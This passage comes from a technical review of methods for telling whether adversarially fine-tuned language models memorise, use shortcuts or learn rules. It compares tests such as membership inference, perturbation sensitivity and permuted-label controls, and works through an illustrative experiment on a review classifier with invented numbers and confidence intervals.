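Restricted and excluded loss are the most informative of these measures, but they require a complete description of the learned algorithm. Nanda and colleagues needed much manual work to get one for a single-layer network, and they say their measures apply only to small networks on this one task. The other methods need only a clean contrast between examples. Merullo and colleagues used random labels that the network could only have memorised, and Dai and colleagues used facts new to the model and questions that required combining them. Adversarial data seldom provide such a contrast, because a correct answer to a difficult question may come from memory or from a rule.

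Researchers have tested these contrasts on models with billions of parameters, so size is less of an obstacle. Results for one kind of training may still not apply to another, and none of the four experiments used adversarial training. The modular-addition network also trained for thousands of passes with strong weight decay, whereas developers often fine-tune a pretrained model for only a few passes. Such a model may already have the rule from pretraining, so fine-tuning might connect that rule to new inputs, as in Wu and colleagues' second phase, instead of building it slowly from nothing.

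Knights-and-knaves puzzles come closer to what restricted and excluded loss require, because the rule for solving them is fully known. But these measures also require knowing how the model solves the puzzles. Xie and colleagues found the layers at which a probe could best tell true claims from false ones, but not the computation that produces this information. Without knowing that computation, a researcher can't isolate or remove it as Nanda and colleagues did with the key frequencies.

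## Comparing the tests and combining them in one experiment

A test for memorisation or shortcuts compares two results that should differ if the model is memorising or using shortcuts. The table lists the main tests and what each can rule out as the whole cause of a gain. The last column gives a known false alarm, a case in which the result suggests the wrong explanation.

| Test | What it compares | What it can rule out | Access needed | Known false alarm |
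|---|---|---|---|---|
| New examples from the same source | Accuracy on training and new examples | Memorisation | Answers, training data | Stored answers can hide a partly formed rule |
| Examples from another source, or with one feature changed | Accuracy with and without the suspected giveaway | Shortcuts that depend on that giveaway | Answers, a way to write the examples | Missing vocabulary looks like a shortcut |
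| Leaving an example out (Feldman's score) | Models trained with and without the example | Memorisation of that example, if no near copies remain | Many training runs | A fact that the model can use flexibly counts as memorised |
| Altered training problems (LiMem) | Original and altered problems | Memorisation, if accuracy is high | Answers, a program that alters problems | Careless reasoning looks like memorisation |
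| New attack after training | Attacks on the model before and after training | Memorised attacks, and shortcuts tied to them | Free use of both models, attackers | A good rule still makes some errors |
| Changed instruction, marked by both rules | Answers under the old and new rule | The shortcut of ignoring the instruction | Answers | The new rule may also make the task harder |
| Membership inference | Confidence on training and new examples | Nothing, though it can detect memorisation | Output probabilities | The new examples may be harder to begin with |
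| Accuracy before copying | Attempts at training problems before the model copies solutions | Memorisation of those solutions | Checkpoints, worked solutions | A reworded copy passes as the model's own work |
| Probe with a control task | Real and random labels | Nothing alone | Activations | The probe's own memorisation looks like the model's knowledge |
| Activation patching | Answers with and without a copied activation | Nothing alone | Activations, and the means to change them | Trying many layers produces lucky successes |
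| Restricted and excluded loss | Loss with only the rule, and without it | Memorisation | A full description of the learned algorithm | A second, unidentified rule would count as memorisation |
| Removing low-curvature parameters | Accuracy before and after the edit | Memorisation, for answers that survive | Parameters, sample text | The edit can delete a rule that the sample text rarely uses |

Several of these tests need only the model's answers and suitable examples, so most developers could run them. But to check whether a test works, an experimenter needs models that memorise to a known degree.

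### Measures that follow the pressure to memorise

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, tried to produce such models. They trained families of language models that differ only in a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which sets the mixture of two losses:

$$L_{\alpha}(\theta)=(1-\alpha)\,L_{1}(\theta)+\alpha\,L_{0.1}(\theta)$$

$L_1$ is the usual loss. To compute $L_{0.1}$, the experimenters divide the model's score for each possible next token by a temperature of 0.1 before converting the scores to probabilities. This makes the training updates larger. Zhang and Emami expect repeated examples to benefit most because they receive many of these updates.

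They used six models with 82 million to 27 billion parameters. For each of five benchmarks, they repeated 50 questions with their answers in the training text and kept 950 other questions for testing. The table shows how several measures changed in GPT-2 Small.

| Measure | At $\alpha=0$ | At a higher $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on trained science questions | 63.5% | 73.2% (at 0.6) |
| Accuracy on new science questions | 63.2% | 64.8% (at 0.6) |
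| Loss on trained examples | 2.41 | 1.74 (at 1) |
| Loss on new examples | 2.58 | 2.56 (at 1) |
| Loss on the endings of texts that occur once in training | 3.42 | 2.94 (at 0.6) |
| Overlap between ten continuations of one prompt | 0.37 | 0.53 (at 1) |
| Accuracy on slightly altered questions from another benchmark | 29.2% | 29.5% (at 1) |

Accuracy and loss on trained examples changed with the pressure to memorise, while the same measures barely changed on new examples. This supports the usual test of comparing training and held-out examples. The overlap between continuations also rose steadily, but any training that makes a model more confident could increase it.

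Accuracy on altered questions showed no clear trend. The model scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it had little accuracy to lose. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether altered inputs can reveal memorisation.

Memorising a text lowers its perplexity, so stronger memorisation should widen the gap in perplexity between new and trained text. Zhang and Emami instead treat a shrinking gap as a sign of stronger memorisation, and on one benchmark the gap fell from 5.70 to 0.58. The gap between the losses in the table does widen, from 0.17 to 0.82.

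The paper's results for the dial, $\alpha$, also appear to conflict. At $\alpha=1$ the formula reduces to training at the single temperature of 0.1, for which the paper separately reports 67.4% accuracy on the trained science questions. But it also reports that accuracy rises with $\alpha$ throughout and has already reached 73.2% at $\alpha=0.6$. Unless the two set-ups differed in some other way, accuracy at $\alpha=1$ should therefore be above 73.2%. Someone should replicate the experiment before using the dial to calibrate other measures.

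### Small input changes in code models

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, start from the hypothesis that a memorised answer collapses after a small change to the input, whereas performance based on a learned skill declines gradually. They tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks. For each input they made five increasingly altered versions, either by paraphrasing the instructions or by giving variables random names. Neither change affects the right answer. If $a_0$ is the model's average score on the original and $a_k$ its score on version $k$, then

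$$\text{sensitivity}=\max_{k}\,(a_k-a_{k+1})$$

Suppose one model scores 0.80, 0.80, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20 on the original and its five altered versions, and another scores 0.80, 0.68, 0.56, 0.44, 0.32 and 0.20. Both lose 0.6 overall, but the sensitivity is 0.6 for the first model, which drops suddenly, and 0.12 for the second, which drops gradually.

The results for StarCoder allow a rough check, because its developers disclosed some of its training data. Its sensitivity was about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems in that data, and much lower on other code-generation benchmarks. That fits the hypothesis, but StarCoder showed no comparable rise on CodeContests, another benchmark included in its training data.

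Low scores are harder to interpret. Many researchers suspect that models have trained on Defects4J, a collection of bugs in Java programs, and CVEFixes, a collection of security patches. Yet sensitivity was only 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other repair benchmarks, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models have learned general skills from these data, but concede that a model that has seen many copies of an example may still be recalling it when it tolerates small changes. As with LiMem, a low score also means little if the model fails on the original input. For instance, a detector that labels almost all code vulnerable would rarely change its answer when variables are renamed.

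A high score also has more than one explanation. Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that it can reflect a gap in knowledge. All eight models were more sensitive when writing tests for a program than when writing the program itself, probably because of the difficulty of the task rather than how much of each benchmark they had memorised.

So sensitivity to small changes is a reason to investigate further, but it is not a measure of memorisation. The safeguards suggested for LiMem would help here too, which are to include changes that alter the right answer and to make the same changes to unseen problems.

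### Discounting text that is likely anyway

Tests based on recitation can mistake common text for memorised text. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because the name is a common placeholder, even if that sentence was in its training data. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, therefore compare the probability of an ending $s$ after its own beginning $p$ with its average probability after $c$ other beginnings $q_i$, drawn at random from the training data:

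$$R=\frac{P(s\mid p)}{\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}P(s\mid q_i)}$$

A text counts as memorised if $P(s\mid p)$ and $R$ both exceed chosen thresholds. The ratio was only 2.9 for "Saginaw Bay" as the ending of a phrase about a tributary, but 3,358 for "Autonomie Club" after "misguided members of the". In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, 55% to 90% of the texts that an earlier criterion counted as memorised failed this stricter one. In a separate set of texts that each occur only once in the training data, about 40% failed.

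To validate the ratio, they compared it with the effect of removing a text from training. They chose 50 Wikipedia texts and retrained a small GPT-2 model without each in turn. The correlation between the two scores was 0.71, but with only 50 texts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.83. Part of the agreement also arises because both scores include the trained model's log-probability for the ending.

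The ratio also cannot distinguish memorisation from reasoning. In modular addition, all 113 answers are equally common, so a network that is certain of the right answer has a ratio of 113 whether it computed the answer or recalled it. For a classifier with two equally common labels, the ratio cannot exceed 2 in either case. Tiwari and colleagues add that their way of sampling beginnings may not suit models trained further after pretraining. Their metric is therefore useful for checking claims about recited text, but not for explaining a gain in accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning.

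The results of recitation tests also depend on the text before the prompt. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026), preceding text changed which training passages three models could continue. The effect was greater when the prompt contained 32 tokens of the passage than with 128. Researchers who compare two models with recitation tests should use long prompts and the same preceding text for both.

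### Membership inference after fine-tuning

Membership inference suits fine-tuned models in one respect, because the original model provides a baseline. In *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods*, Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 to predict text and measured how much more probable each passage became than under the original model. They set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flagged no more than 10% of new passages as training data. Random guessing at that rate would identify about 10% of the training passages.

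The attack identified more training passages as fine-tuning went on, while perplexity on new text stayed flat. This memorisation did not show up in ordinary test scores, just as in adversarially trained image networks.

The attack's success also depended heavily on which parameters were fine-tuned. On Wikipedia text, it found 19.2% of the training passages when all the parameters were fine-tuned and 81.6% when only the output layer was, though perplexity on new text was similar in both cases. GPT-2's output layer has 38.6 million parameters because it scores every token in the vocabulary. A two-label classifier built on the smaller BERT model has only about 1,500 parameters in its output layer, so the result may not apply to it.

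Mireshghallah and colleagues point out that a low rate does not rule out memorisation, because a stronger attack might find more. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, show how much the choice of attack matters. They fine-tuned the output layer of Llama-2-7B and measured how often each attack ranked a training example above a new one, where 0.5 is chance. On a data set for turning structured facts into sentences, an attack based on the loss scored 0.90, while one based on the least probable tokens scored 0.46. On news summaries, the second attack did better, scoring 0.96 against 0.82 for the first.

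A high score can also come from the choice of new examples. On the structured facts, the loss attack scored 0.90, but an attack that subtracts the original model's loss scored 0.68, so the new examples may have been harder from the start. Prompt tuning leaves the model unchanged and trains only eight vectors placed in front of the input, which can hardly store many of the 35,000 training examples. The loss attack still scored 0.58 after prompt tuning.

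The two papers rank the methods differently. With Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia text, Hou and colleagues found more leakage after fine-tuning all the parameters (1.00) than after fine-tuning only the output layer (0.89). They compared models after the same number of passes, whereas Mireshghallah and colleagues compared models with similar perplexity on new text. The models and attacks also differed. An experimenter comparing adversarial with ordinary fine-tuning should therefore try several attacks and compare models that do equally well on new examples.

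A successful attack shows only that the model responds differently to its training examples. A model that has learned the task may still be more confident about examples it has seen, so the attack cannot show how many of its right answers depend on memory.

### Choosing control groups

An adversarially fine-tuned model has trained for longer than the original, on new texts with new labels. A researcher can find out what the difficult examples contributed by training a control model on the same number of ordinary examples. She can test the effect of the labels by training a second control on the same difficult texts with their labels shuffled. This second control can only memorise its labels, like the image networks trained on random labels.

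Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Adaptability in Pre-trained Language Models with 500 Tasks*, tested permuted labels on T5, a pretrained transformer. They trained it on lists of 1,000 word pairs that followed a real relation, such as synonyms or people and their fathers, and on lists of random pairs. Fine-tuned T5 memorised even the random pairs, usually after about 20,000 updates. It learned real relations faster than permuted versions of the same relations.

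That difference could arise because knowledge from pretraining helps the model learn real relations, because it conflicts with the permuted ones, or both. The conflict seems important, because T5 learned random pairs faster than permuted real ones. Li and colleagues infer that labels that contradict the model's knowledge are harder to learn than arbitrary ones. A control with permuted labels may therefore underestimate how easily a model can memorise correct labels.

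### One experiment for an adversarially fine-tuned transformer

Suppose a developer has a transformer that sorts restaurant reviews into favourable and unfavourable. The right label is the reviewer's present opinion of the restaurant. The developer has three families of attack:

- A sentence at the end describes a different restaurant.
- A sentence at the end describes an earlier visit.
- The reviewer quotes someone else's verdict and disagrees with it.

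She trains on the first two families and leaves out the third. From the same starting model she trains three groups, using the same settings and number of updates:

| Group | Training examples | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2,000 reviews from the two trained families | Measure the gain |
| Ordinary control | 2,000 new ordinary reviews | Remove the effect of further training |
| Permuted control | The 2,000 adversarial reviews with shuffled labels | Show how well the model can memorise without a rule |

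She splits the original reviews into training and test sets before making the adversarial versions, so that versions of the same review never appear in both sets. Each group has five runs with different random seeds, which set the order of the examples and the starting values of any new parameters. She saves a checkpoint after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 passes. She chooses which checkpoint to report using a separate set of new reviews from the trained families, because choosing by the final test scores would exaggerate the gain.

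After training, she commissions a new attack. For each attempt, a person has ten minutes to rewrite a review so that the model mislabels it, without changing the reviewer's opinion. The attackers may use any method, and they do not know which model they face. They make 500 attempts against the adversarial group and 500 against the ordinary control, spread over the seeds, which takes up to 167 hours. Other people then check that the right label has not changed.

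The numbers in the next table are invented. They are percentages after four passes, averaged over the seeds, with 500 items in each test. The last four columns show what the adversarial group might score in four cases.

| Test | Ordinary control | Memorisation | Shortcut | Task structure | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training reviews | 54 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| New reviews, trained families | 54 | 56 | 91 | 91 | 86 |
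| New reviews, left-out family | 54 | 54 | 55 | 87 | 66 |
| New attacks withstood | 40 | 41 | 44 | 74 | 52 |
| Ordinary reviews | 92 | 91 | 86 | 93 | 91 |

The memorisation and task-structure columns follow the same pattern as the earlier example with "not". The model in the shortcut column might be using only the first sentence. That shortcut works for both trained families, where the misleading sentence comes last, but fails on ordinary reviews where the verdict comes at the end.

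A real but narrow skill could produce much the same scores as the shortcut. The developer can distinguish them by moving the misleading sentence to the beginning, a kind of controlled change that researchers have made with challenge sets. A model that relies on the first sentence would then score well below 50%, while one that recognises remarks about other restaurants or earlier visits would keep most of its gain.

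In all four cases, the permuted control should score about 50% on new adversarial reviews. If it scored clearly above the ordinary control, some of the gain would come from the model getting used to the form of the texts rather than learning how they relate to their labels.

### How the mixed case might develop

These invented percentages follow the mixed case through training:

| Passes | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
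|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training reviews | 74 | 85 | 93 | 98 | 100 |
| New reviews, trained families | 72 | 81 | 86 | 86 | 85 |
| New reviews, left-out family | 59 | 64 | 66 | 65 | 61 |
| Training reviews found by membership inference | 12 | 17 | 28 | 52 | 79 |
| Permuted control, shuffled labels reproduced | 51 | 54 | 66 | 85 | 97 |

After four passes, the permuted control reproduces only 66% of its labels, while the adversarial group reproduces 93% of its own. Memorisation alone probably does not explain the 93%, although the results with T5 suggest that correct labels would be easier to memorise than shuffled ones. Between 4 and 16 passes, membership inference finds many more training reviews and accuracy on the left-out family falls. A developer who tested only on new reviews from the trained families would miss both changes, because accuracy there stays almost the same.

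### Confidence intervals for 500 test items

In the mixed case, the adversarial group scores 66% on the left-out family. For one model and 500 independent items, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$0.66\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.66\times0.34}{500}}=0.66\pm0.042$$

or 62% to 70%. The gain over the ordinary control matters more than the score itself. Because both models answer the same 500 reviews, the developer can compare them review by review. Suppose that in one pair of runs the adversarially trained model alone is right on $b=100$ reviews, and the control alone is right on $c=40$. The gain is 60 reviews, or 12 points, and its interval is

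$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=0.12\pm0.045$$

with $n=500$. The gain is therefore between 7.5 and 16.5 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from different reviews would widen the margin to 6 points.

This interval accounts for the choice of reviews but not for chance differences between training runs. If the five seeds give gains of 8, 11, 12, 13 and 16 points, the average is 12 and its 95% interval, from the $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom, is 8.4 to 15.6. This second interval treats the 500 reviews as fixed. To account for both sources of variation, the developer can repeatedly draw seeds and reviews at random, with replacement, and recalculate the gain each time.

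Reviews from the same template are not independent. If 25 templates each supply 20 of the 500 reviews, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the test provides about as much information as 172 independent reviews. The margin of error for a score of 66% then rises from 4 points to 7. In that case the developer should draw whole templates rather than single reviews when she recalculates.

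### The share of the gain that transfers

Let $G_{\text{new}}$ be the gain over the ordinary control on new reviews from the trained families, and $G_{\text{out}}$ the gain on the left-out family. The share that transfers is

$$T=\frac{G_{\text{out}}}{G_{\text{new}}}=\frac{66-54}{86-54}=\frac{12}{32}\approx 38\%$$

Suppose that 185 reviews from the trained families are classified correctly by the adversarially trained model alone, and 25 by the control alone. $G_{\text{new}}$ is then 32 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Combining the uncertainty of the two gains gives an interval for $T$ of roughly 22% to 53%. A test with 500 reviews per family can therefore show that some of the gain transfers, but it gives only a rough estimate of the share. When $G_{\text{new}}$ is close to zero, as in the memorisation column, $T$ is meaningless and the developer should report only the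 two gains.

$T$ also depends on how hard the left-out family is. The developer can correct for this by repeating the experiment, leaving out each family in turn. She can then test the models that trained on the third family on the same 500 reviews. If they score 78%, direct training gains 24 points over the ordinary control, and training on other families gains half as much, which gives a second estimate of 50%. This estimate compares models tested on the same reviews, so a difference in difficulty between families cannot distort it in the same way.
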